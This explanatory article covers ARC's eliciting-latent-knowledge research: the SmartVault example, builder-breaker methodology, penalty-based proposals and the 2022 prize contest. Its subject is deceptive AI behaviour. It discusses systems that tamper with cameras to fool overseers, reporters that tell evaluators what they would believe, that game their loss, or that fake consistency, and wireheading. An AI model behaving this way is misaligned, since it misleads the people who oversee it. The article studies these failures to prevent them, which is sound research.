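# Builder-breaker research and the prizes for eliciting latent knowledge

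## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer honestly when people ask it about things they cannot check themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report in December 2021. Paul Christiano had founded the research organisation that year to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Early in 2022 ARC invited the public to propose solutions and awarded $274,000 in prizes (Alignment Research Center, *ELK prize results*).

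The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since dropped most of the solutions that the report tried out, as *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* acknowledges, but researchers elsewhere still work on the problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses it as an obstacle to any argument that an AI system is safe because it is honest, since a guarantee about a model's outputs gives no assurance about its internal beliefs if the two need not match.

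The word "latent" comes from statistics, where a latent variable is one that the investigator does not observe and has to infer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Until then the planet was latent for all of them. The 2021 report does not specify for whom the knowledge in ELK is latent, and Friedl and colleagues take it to be latent for whoever is asking the questions. The model may know more than the questioner because it has sensors the questioner lacks, or because it draws better conclusions from the same readings. For example, a drone and a person might both receive the drone's laser scans, but only the drone might be able to interpret them.

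### The diamond in the vault

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators to protect it from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system uses a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the outcomes in some of these forecasts as good or bad. The system learns to predict these ratings, searches through many action sequences, and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

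The search selects action sequences by how the forecast looks. Some sequences stop the thief. Others replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, so the forecast still appears to show the diamond on its pedestal. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the report, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A system capable of stopping him would gain nothing by doing so, because its reward depends on the camera image.

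The owner could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not enough. A sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat any given set of sensors, and an owner shouldn't have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the security system itself. A human inspector is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the vault could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself.

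The predictor has information the owner lacks. Once a photograph covers the lens, the image no longer depends on what happens in the room. A predictor that didn't account for the photograph would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal after the theft. So one that predicts the image correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the image it outputs looks normal. ARC uses "knows" in roughly this sense, and often puts the word in quotation marks.

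The diamond example stands in for larger problems. The report also gives the grimmer example of a factory in Tanzania that AI systems are building and that no human understands well enough to tell whether it makes weapons. Like the question about the pedestal, the question of what the factory makes has a factual answer, but the people asking can judge only by appearances.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

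ARC's remedy is to ask the model. Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers that the diamond is not in the room, the owner rejects the action sequence without needing to understand how the trick would have worked.

The reporter has to learn from correctly labeled examples, and the obvious strategy is to collect ones that are easy to label. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and its occasional attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anyone to spot. People label these episodes with confidence, and the developers train the reporter on the labels. They hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and the episodes become too hard to follow. This hope is plausible because the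 predictor has already worked out what is happening, and translating that into human language may well be the most natural way for the reporter to answer. In an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reported that many of the machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected some strategy of this kind to succeed.

Yet training of this kind might produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* takes what the predictor represents as true and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer. Suppose the owner asks each of them whether the diamond is in the room:

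| World | Camera image | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera faked | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the first row and the clumsy thefts that show up on camera, for which both reporters answer "no". The reporters disagree only in the second row, where the fakery has fooled the human as well. The two therefore have exactly the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on all the data that people can label correctly. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower the loss, could arrive at either one, and the loss can't be used to predict which. Adding correctly labelled second-row cases would give the two reporters different losses, but the people labelling the data can't recognize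 these cases.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a few second-row episodes enter the training set with the label "yes", the human simulator reproduces the error and the direct translator does not, so training favours the human simulator. ARC mostly assumes clean data because it considers the problem hard enough without labelling errors. A human simulator is no use to the owner, because it approves every plan that would fool a person and so leaves the vault's search procedure no better than it was without a reporter.

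The same problem can arise without a vault or a human judge. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict whether computer code is correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. Even if every training label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict instead, and the difference will show only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. Because the judge could also be an automatic test, they use the term "evaluation simulator". Christiano's earlier post used the terms "intended policy" and "instrumental policy", the second covering any model that games its loss function. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still explains ELK using the 2021 report's terms, "direct translator" and "human simulator".

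Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world, and *honest* if it gives the value that the model itself finds most probable. The goal of ELK is to get honest answers. If the predictor misses a theft, a direct translator will answer that the diamond is safe. This is a failure of prediction that no elicitation method could repair.

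### Bayes nets and mismatched concepts

Reasoning about which reporter a training method would produce requires some picture of how the predictor works internally. In ARC's standard test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node is a variable ("is the diamond in the room?", "what is the voltage on this wire?") and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference in a Bayes net means fixing the variables whose values have been observed and computing the probabilities of the possible values of all the others.

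In Christiano and colleagues' version, the predictor takes the first part of the video and the sequence of actions as given, infers everything else, and from that predicts the second part of the video. The human who labels the data has a different Bayes net, sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers from the nodes relevant to the question.

A direct translator is a set of functions from the predictor's nodes to the human's. Suppose the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator can search the points until it finds the diamond, check which of the three descriptions covers that point, and set the human's node accordingly. A human simulator takes only the video and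 the actions from the predictor and runs the human's own inference on them, so it discards everything the predictor had inferred about the world beyond what the video shows.

ARC models the predictor as a Bayes net, though no one there thinks a trained neural network literally is one. ARC gives two reasons for this simplification. First, a predictor might sometimes reason this way about some parts of the world, and a method meant to work for every predictor has to work for that one. Second, it would be strange if a method worked for messy, real predictors but failed for a tidy one. The first reason is solid, given the standard ARC sets itself. The second is an intuition, and ARC presents it as one. Some regularity in real networks might conceivably make honest reporting easier, though ARC guesses that their messiness would make it harder.

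The diamond and the points in space are a mild case of *ontology mismatch*, a gap between the predictor's ontology, the set of concepts in which it models the world, and the one people use. A person might think in terms of rigid objects while the model represents only atoms. Or a model might forecast events from large social regularities without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues find such clean examples useful to think with, but worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's internal workings correspond to nothing a human would recognise as a concept. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies the mapping between the predictor's model of the world and the human's as the core difficulty.

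Christiano had set out the reason for concern more formally in a post that preceded the report, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *S′* be the set of states in the AI's model and *S* the set of states in the human's. Let *O′* and *O* give the observations that each state would produce, and let *P* be the human's probabilities. The intended reporter needs a map *c* from *S′* to *S* that sends each state to its proper counterpart. The bad one uses an indirect map:

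*c\**(*s′*) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O′*(*s′*))

The indirect map, *c\**, takes a state in the AI's model, generates the video that state would produce, and returns what a human would infer from the video. If REAL′ is the AI's state in which the event on camera is happening and FAKE′ is the one in which someone has hacked the camera to show it, then *c* sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, while *c\** sends both to REAL, as in the table above. *c\** requires only the two models of the world and their links to observation, but the reporter must contain *c* as a further object, which may be very complicated when the concepts match badly. If training tends towards simpler solutions, the mismatch makes training more likely to produce the human simulator. Christiano thought the problem real but called the argument "kind of shaky", since nobody had compared the complexity of the two maps in a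 worked example.

The 2021 report uses the name "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the whole difficulty is finding the right correspondence between the model's concepts and people's. It leaves open whether that case makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Friedl and colleagues exclude it from their formal treatment by assuming that the model and its developers share one set of variables. They concede that without this assumption, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the model.

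### What ARC would accept as a solution

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* keeps the problem manageable by asking only for honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of ELK and use borderline cases to show what it requires. If an AI assembles a strawberry atom by atom, they do not require it to settle whether the result is really a strawberry. But if someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, the model must not report that the same chair has been there all along, even if it represents the world as constantly shifting physical fields.

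ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and works instead from a list of signs that together make a case of it convincing. The question concerns something definite in the world, with effects that people can observe and roughly understand, the model can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation tracks the thing in question and improves its performance by doing so. The faked camera example shows all of these signs. ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because an AI that can reliably tell people whether they are safe leaves them time to work out harder questions themselves. The definition of the problem does not depend on this hope about the future.

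A solution must also meet two severe requirements. The first is that it be competitive with a model trained in the ordinary way, with no provision for honesty. The honest version must do the original task about as well, run in similar time, and need "only a small amount more computation" to train. If honest answers cost many times more, developers may well do without them, and ARC wants to remove the economic incentive to deploy the risky system. This requirement rules out any scheme that brings human understanding up to the model's level at enormous expense.

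The solution must also hold in the worst case: the reporter must be honest however training shapes the predictor's internals, including in ways that nobody considers likely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) fears that a method that works on systems of about human ability will fail soon after they surpass it, with little warning and no time to devise another. The worst-case standard is also practical. Because one plausible failure is enough to eliminate a method, researchers can test methods on paper, with one person proposing a training strategy and another looking for a case that breaks it. ARC acknowledges that such work may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. It was also unclear whether any method could meet the standard. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress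 within a year at 25%.

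## How the builder-breaker game is played

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. One researcher can play both roles. Christiano's earlier *My research methodology* (2021) outlines the same practice, in which he alternates between inventing alignment algorithms and inventing stories about how they fail.

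### The rules of a round

A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the data reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may challenge the scenario, either by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

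If the challenge succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. If it fails, the builder can often revise the desired reporter, perhaps using ideas from the bad one, before giving up on the strategy. The SmartVault example was an informal round of the game, in which the two Bayes nets were the breaker's test case and the human simulator was the bad reporter.

The breaker can leave almost everything else about the imagined world unspecified, such as who is president, but the bad answer must clearly fail on the kind of straightforward question that narrow ELK covers. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake makes a good counterexample, but one who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues also ignore silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly until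 2022 and then says "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques to prevent them.

Under the worst-case standard, the breaker only has to show that training could plausibly produce the bad reporter, not that it is likely to. The breaker can also win by showing that the strategy requires too many resources.

### Choosing the next move

A proposal usually starts as a loose idea, such as labelling only the cases people feel sure about, that could lead to many training strategies. The breaker first looks for a single counterexample that defeats all of them. If that is difficult, the builder adds detail to give the breaker a more definite target. Neither player normally has to be fully precise, but both should be able to add precision on request, just as a mathematician may write an informal proof believing it could be formalised. If nobody can make a vague counterexample precise,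 the researchers have relied too much on their intuitions.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano keeps a stock of algorithms and failure stories, and what he does next depends on the state of that stock:

| State of play | Next move |
|---|---|
| A class of algorithms has no known failure | Look for one story that defeats the whole class |
| The search finds nothing | Specify the algorithm further, which makes failures easier to find |
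| A fully precise algorithm still has no known failure | Implement it and see how it works |
| All current algorithms fail | Design a new one around the known failures |
| All fail, and new ideas have run out | Work out the failure stories in detail and check them for contradictions |
| The stories hold up, and there are still no new ideas | Combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible |

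When checking the stories, Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world and discards every story that violates it. His example is the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the claim that people with aligned AI can gain influence about as effectively as unaligned AI systems can. Any resulting solution is only as reliable as the assumption, so he wants such assumptions stated openly.

The game can therefore end in two ways. A proposal may survive every attempt to break it, in which case it is ready for practical tests. Or the researchers may find a hard case in which every proposal they can think of fails, and come to doubt that a solution exists. Christiano also considers the second outcome a kind of victory, because it could reveal which facts about real AI systems any successful method would have to rely on.

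### Where proposals come from

These rules leave open how a builder comes up with a proposal. Mark Xu, one of the 2021 report's authors, takes up that question in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws on long conversations with Christiano. Xu thinks many people picture theory as someone sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives. He compares it to experimental research, with thought experiments and toy examples in place of data, and describes four modes of work:

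- deciding what should happen in realistic cases;
- translating that into requirements for cases simple enough to work through by hand;
- stating a general algorithm that meets the requirements;
- searching for cases in which the algorithm does something unwanted.

Xu often spends a day or two in one mode and would start to worry after about three, because theorists get feedback by moving between modes. He finds searching for failures much easier than the other modes if the algorithm and the requirements are precise.

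One of his toy cases reduces the vault to a few logical variables. Let *d* mean that the diamond is in the room, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ mean that someone has hacked the first or second camera to show a diamond. The camera images *x* and *y* are then:

*x* = *d* OR *h*₁
*y* = *d* OR *h*₂

A reporter that outputs *d* is a direct translator. A reporter that outputs *x* AND *y* matches the cameras whenever they agree, so it gives the wrong answer if someone has stolen the diamond and hacked both. Xu is unsure about a third candidate, *d* AND NOT *h*₁ AND NOT *h*₂, which answers no whenever anyone has tampered with a camera, even if the diamond is there.

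Now suppose that a single hack, *h*, controls both cameras. Both images equal *d* OR *h*, and swapping *d* and *h* leaves these formulas unchanged, so no algorithm could tell from them which variable is the diamond and which is the hack. Xu then goes back to the realistic case and asks what structure the toy version left out, rather than concluding that ELK is impossible.

Xu wants researchers to be able to point to concrete progress every few days or weeks. A commenter objected that this advice would have screened out important science. Charles Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* with no such target, and later puzzled over why species change for about a year and a half before he thought of natural selection. Michael Faraday did many of his experiments on electricity because they seemed interesting. These cases don't refute Xu's advice, which he offers for only one kind of research, but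 they do suggest that the game is better at testing ideas than at producing unfamiliar ones.

Xu calls most of the proposals in the 2021 report "potshots", meaning direct attempts to solve the realistic problem. They were worth trying in case the problem was easy, and their failures helped show what made it hard.

### A run from the 2021 report: better data

Training on easy questions does not rule out the human simulator, so the builder can look for training data on which the two reporters would give different answers. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of getting such data.

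They start by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now makes mistakes in training, because the labels come from the operator.

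The breaker responds with a reporter that still uses human concepts but reasons more thoroughly than the observer, as if it checked all hundred vulnerabilities. It detects the operator's tricks whenever the predictor does, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. It fails later, when a stronger AI uses an attack beyond human understanding, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

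To close that gap, the builder gives the humans AI assistants that help them learn more about the world. Schemes for training such assistants include *debate* and *iterated amplification*, which break a hard task into parts small enough for people to judge. These schemes have problems, but ARC assumes for the sake of argument that they work and that the assistants are honest. The operator can then carry out and correctly label attacks that no unaided person would understand.

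This time the breaker objects that the humans and their assistants may need more computation than the predictor to acquire the same knowledge, because they learn through explanations, arguments and experiments, while the predictor learned through gradient descent. ARC compares training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Training the explaining model could easily take far more computation.

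Because a solution must be competitive, the humans may run out of resources before they understand everything the predictor does. A reporter that relies on the best understanding they can reach will then pass every check in training but miss tampering that depends on what they don't understand. The builder could reply that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. ARC would accept that as a legitimate move but does not see how anyone would establish it.

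If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science does, people may be able to use it to improve their own picture of the world, an approach called *imitative generalization*. A search procedure goes through possible changes to the humans' Bayes net, estimates how well people would predict the data after adopting each one, and selects the change that gives the best predictions. The humans then use the improved net to label episodes.

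The breaker points out that the best net might have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could forecast the video without being able to say where the diamond was. ARC compares them to people who receive code from aliens for a simulation that contains our world. They might eventually work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects, and the right answer might seem obvious once they found it. But ARC wants an account of how they would recognise the right correspondence in any model the breaker might propose, because without one the builder still has no reliable way to get answers from a model that predicts well.

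### A run from the 2021 report: penalties

The builder's other option is a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalises some feature of the bad reporter. Both reporters fit the training data equally well, so the penalty alone determines which one training favours.

The first candidate is complexity, but a direct translator may not stay simpler than a human simulator as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, and the size of that model is fixed. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's Bayes net, but that specification can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms of physical fields, a translator that counts the people in a room has to work up through atoms, molecules and solid bodies.

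A hypothetical example shows how the penalty can favor the wrong reporter. Suppose both reporters have a training error of 0.010, and the objective adds 0.001 for every thousand bits in a reporter's description. The human simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe, whatever the size of the predictor. The direct translator covers 100 human concepts, each of which takes 30 bits with a small predictor and 200 bits with a large one.

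| Predictor | Reporter | Error | Description | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Direct translator | 0.010 | 3,000 bits | 0.003 | **0.013** |
| Small | Human simulator | 0.010 | 10,000 bits | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Large | Direct translator | 0.010 | 20,000 bits | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Large | Human simulator | 0.010 | 10,000 bits | 0.010 | **0.020** |

Training minimises the total, so it selects the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one. Changing the penalty's weight makes no difference, because when the errors are equal, the shorter description has the lower total at any positive weight. The builder could train a reporter for one narrow question, so the translator has to cover only one concept. That helps in this example, but with a sufficiently complicated predictor, translating even one concept could take more than 10,000 bits.

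The builder next penalises computation time. A human simulator has to run all of the human's inference to answer a single question, while a direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. Looking them up takes a long time too if the predictor has, say, 10¹³ nodes. But the translator might still be faster, because a larger predictor gives it more completed work to reuse.

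The breaker only needs to suppose that inference in the training examples is fairly easy for humans. The simulator then needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator needs increasingly more. Adding harder examples may not help, since neither reporter could solve a problem as hard as decrypting a message, and such a problem would not distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than their earlier ones. They can't rule out a dataset hard enough to favour the direct translator, and leave the possibility for further research.

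Another penalty exploits the order of the predictor's computations. The finished video comes last, or furthest "downstream". A human simulator needs the video, whereas a direct translator needs only the events that lead up to it. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads. A separate penalty on the reporter's own computation stops it from redoing the predictor's work. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips after he has gone. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether a person would notice the rip.

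The breaker responds with a reporter that stops even earlier. It answers "yes" as soon as it can establish that either the diamond will be in the room or people will believe that it is. For example, a thief might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, it may still be uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but people will believe it is safe either way. The bad reporter can answer "yes" at that point, before an honest reporter could determine whether the diamond will be stolen.

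ARC tries two more penalties:

- **Working with many predictors.** A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor stores its concepts, while a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The builder penalises reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker's reporter memorises what its own predictor looks like and answers nonsensically if it finds a different one. This costs little when the predictor is large but simple to describe, like a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same few laws.
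- **Inconsistency across inputs.** The builder compares a reporter's answers in many situations. A human simulator might report tampering in one episode and deny it in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see. The breaker proposes a reporter that works out how to look consistent under any check a human can apply. ARC suspects that such a reporter always exists and may be cheap to run, but calls its argument "very far from watertight".

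The counterexamples get weaker as the run goes on. The breaker can describe a specific bad reporter that gets exactly the same loss as the good one when trained on easy questions, but has only reasons to suspect that some cheating strategy can satisfy the consistency penalty with little computation. Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of the problem was finding any objective at all that favours the direct translator. By the end, they were unsure whether there was one fundamental difficulty or a collection of technical ones.

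### You get what you train for

Many of the breaker's moves generalise the human simulator. In these moves, the breaker proposes a reporter that models whatever process judges its answers. Such a reporter will do at least as well in training as an honest one. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues more generally that feedback that fits the intended lesson will also fit a precise model of the feedback process.

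Improving the process that produces the labels changes what the bad reporter has to model. It models the observer if an observer supplies the labels, or the best reasoning available to the operator if an operator with AI assistants supplies them. The builder tried to escape this pattern with regularizers, which judge how a reporter works as well as what it answers, so the breaker needed more intricate counterexamples.

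Demski warns against reading such arguments as predictions. The claim about "wireheading", in which an AI system trained on rewards seizes control of its own reward signal, is only that a reward signal can't rule it out. Someone new to the field could easily conclude that researchers are confident it will happen. Demski would be just as suspicious of a safety plan that relied on the system wireheading, and the breaker would then ask what happens if it doesn't.

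### A failure story that needed repair

Breakers also make mistakes. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a failure story about imitative generalization that turned out to contradict itself. The AI in the story learns to model the world at the level of atoms. It predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms people are made of, and reads the training data off the simulated computer that stores it. It has no explicit account of how atoms relate to people, cameras or diamonds.

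Imitative generalization scores a model by how plausible people find it and how well it lets them predict the data. In this story the atomic facts already predict everything. Adding a statement about which atoms make up the diamond makes the model longer, and so less probable in advance, without improving its predictions. The search therefore drops the facts people would need to tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

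The computer running the AI is part of the world that the AI is simulating, and a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself, so the story is impossible. Christiano repaired the story by weakening its assumption. The AI must treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien. The statements that connect them to human concepts would still make the model less probable without improving its predictions. After further thought, he concluded that this version could probably happen.

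Asking for detail exposed an impossibility that the summary had hidden, which shows that the challenge step is useful. The episode also shows how hard it is for a builder to win this way, because the repaired story is vaguer than the original and leaves fewer places for a contradiction to show up.

### What counts as plausible

The game depends on which failure stories the breaker may tell, and the discussion under *My research methodology* concentrated on this point. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah approved of the general method but asked how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough to send him back to looking for algorithms. Shah used the example of iterated amplification, which people had objected years earlier would struggle to translate between two languages if the human helpers knew only one of them. He thought Christiano's later argument against amplification was a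 clearer and more general statement of the same objection, and asked what had changed.

Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He doubted there was ever a time when he couldn't tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. But as late as mid-2017 he thought it might work without many big changes, and by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. His move to more applied work in 2016 had also slowed the development of his views. He saw no sharp line between changing an algorithm substantially and replacing it. On this account, a plausible failure story rules out a proposal in its current form but doesn't determine when to abandon the approach behind it.

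In another comment, Shah described a story that seems to work against any proposal: the designers failed to consider some circumstance, the model learned a rule that fails there, and disaster follows. Christiano said that he starts from roughly this story, then asks what the model learned, why it performed well in training and why it would go on to kill people. He may ask for more detail about any part of the story, but only a limited number of times, since nobody could fill in a model's billion parameters one by one. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. Shah answered that he would find the method hard to use because he didn't yet share the necessary intuitions, though he did not present this as a judgement on its value.

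Another commenter arranged the possible standards on a scale of five:

1. *Naive alignment:* someone can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. *Typical-case alignment:* people have searched hard for failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. *Worst-case alignment:* people have searched hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
4. *Ordinary paranoia:* people can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
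5. *Security mindset:* in addition, people can argue for the scheme's safety from concrete premises, each of which is very likely to be true.

The commenter placed Christiano at worst-case alignment, but pointed out that this position depends on the word "plausible", which can be read loosely enough to give ordinary paranoia or strictly enough to give typical-case alignment. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously not credible. He regarded the security mindset as a more distant stopping point for the same method, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before researchers reached it. After many failed attempts to break a proposal, they could start looking for an argument that no failure story is possible.

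That answer is reasonable as long as proposals keep failing in fairly simple cases, because strict and lenient judges would both reject them. It gives less guidance when a proposal fails only in a very strange case. One researcher might then keep looking while another declared the problem solved, and the rules could not settle the disagreement.

Demski's version of the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* handles this by letting the builder argue for a probable conclusion instead of a certain one. If the breaker raises an unlikely case, the builder has to state an assumption that makes it unlikely, and the players judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a comment, Demski gave the example of a safety argument that requires at least one coin to land heads. The breaker objects that all the coins might land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be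 too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the objection no longer matters. The players also have to consider whether an improbable counterexample is one of many similar ones, which together might be too probable to dismiss.

A commenter writing as TurnTrout thought the game could still mislead people, because researchers who repeatedly assume that each speculative danger is real may explore contorted solutions and overlook simpler ones. His example was an agent that has learned from ordinary data and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. Whether it comes to value diamonds or the reward process depends on details of the training that people could investigate, but a breaker might persuade them to drop the approach first. Demski answered that the builder can make this argument or test the assumption, and that players should return to abandoned proposals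 when others get stuck. TurnTrout then said he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the idealised process.

### The comparison with cryptography

Theoretical computer scientists also design algorithms for the worst case, but they usually know exactly what a case is. In *My research methodology*, Christiano accepts that this is a large difference but argues that it is smaller than it looks. A theorist may start with a vague hard case, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with only two links between them, and reason about how an algorithm would fail on it without drawing the full graph. Theorists can trust this reasoning because they have long practice at making vague cases precise. Christiano thinks people can develop a similar skill with failure stories.

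He draws a parallel with the early days of modern cryptography. In his description, researchers began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as *semantic security*, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents. Researchers developing interactive proofs likewise worked with intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

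Christiano also describes how his approach to alignment differs from theoretical computer science. Computer science theorists can list every point and link in a graph, but nobody can describe the world completely, so the theorists have a firmer basis for judging what counts as a hard case. Most of their field also moves quickly from informal stories to exact definitions. Christiano attributes this partly to the field's tastes, and adds that very few people have worked on alignment in his way. Cryptography got from an informal stage to good definitions, but alignment may not.

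Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Christiano was unsure. In his experience, theorists can usually describe attacks that a practical system's security proof does not cover, and such systems fail mainly because people give security a low priority. He guessed from a quick look at one theoretical analysis that this was true of SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins. He also doubted that the two fields are alike in the relevant way, because cryptographers defend against existing adversaries, while alignment seemed to him more about not creating one. He acknowledged that concrete cases of careful analyses going wrong in subtle ways might make him more pessimistic.

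### Using the game to find unclear concepts

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski uses the game to discover which definitions alignment research needs. He treats it as a cooperative exercise in which the players map the possible plans together, each responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. A good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can offer only a fiddly technical objection, that is a good sign, because it suggests that the informal plan is plausible and must be stated more exactly before anyone can judge it. Play therefore tends to move from informal arguments to formal ones.

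Demski finds that the same unclear terms keep hindering progress, including "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". He suggests playing the game with the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe until a vague but plausible plan emerges, then listing the terms that need sharper definitions before the plan can go further, and trying to define them. He recommends starting with the whole problem because a solution worked out for one part in isolation may not fit into any overall plan.

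ARC postpones this kind of work because in each of its counterexamples so far, the model clearly knows that its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues would count a proposal as significant progress if its failures left room for argument about what the model really knew. They don't expect to have a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it.

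## The contest entries and the counterexamples that broke them

In January and February 2022, outsiders took the builder's role and sent the Alignment Research Center (ARC) 197 proposals. In its account of the results, ARC sorts about 90% of them into families and gives the counterexample that it thinks defeats each family. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admits that it underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Of the 29 entries on its list of prize-winners, 16 are versions of a single idea, a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI.

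The convergence is only limited evidence that there are few plausible strategies to find, because the contestants had all started from the same report and the same list of counterexamples. ARC had also advised them to look inside the model because it doubted that better data alone could solve the problem. And it grouped the entries by the counterexample that broke them, so proposals with quite different mechanisms could end up in one family.

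ARC both judged the entries and looked for counterexamples to them. It encouraged contestants to post their proposals but did not publish every entry, so outsiders can't fully check its classification. ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to go back and correct mistakes, so not winning a prize is weak evidence against a proposal. In the contest's discussion thread, ARC described its standard for breaking a proposal as "exhibiting an unambiguous failure". A failure did not count if the AI might simply have misunderstood the question.

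### Better sensors and new experiments

The exchange of proposals and counterexamples began before the contest. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (December 2021), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered suggestions from David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. The four hoped that another sensor or experiment would expose tampering, or that covert tampering would look enough like visible tampering for people to recognise it.

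One suggestion was to hold back some sensors, so that people see their readings before labelling an episode but the predictor never has to forecast them. A human simulator can adapt by predicting every sensor's readings and answering as a person who had seen them all would. This takes little extra computation if the AI can notice the held-back sensors or guess their likely locations from the owner's past behaviour.

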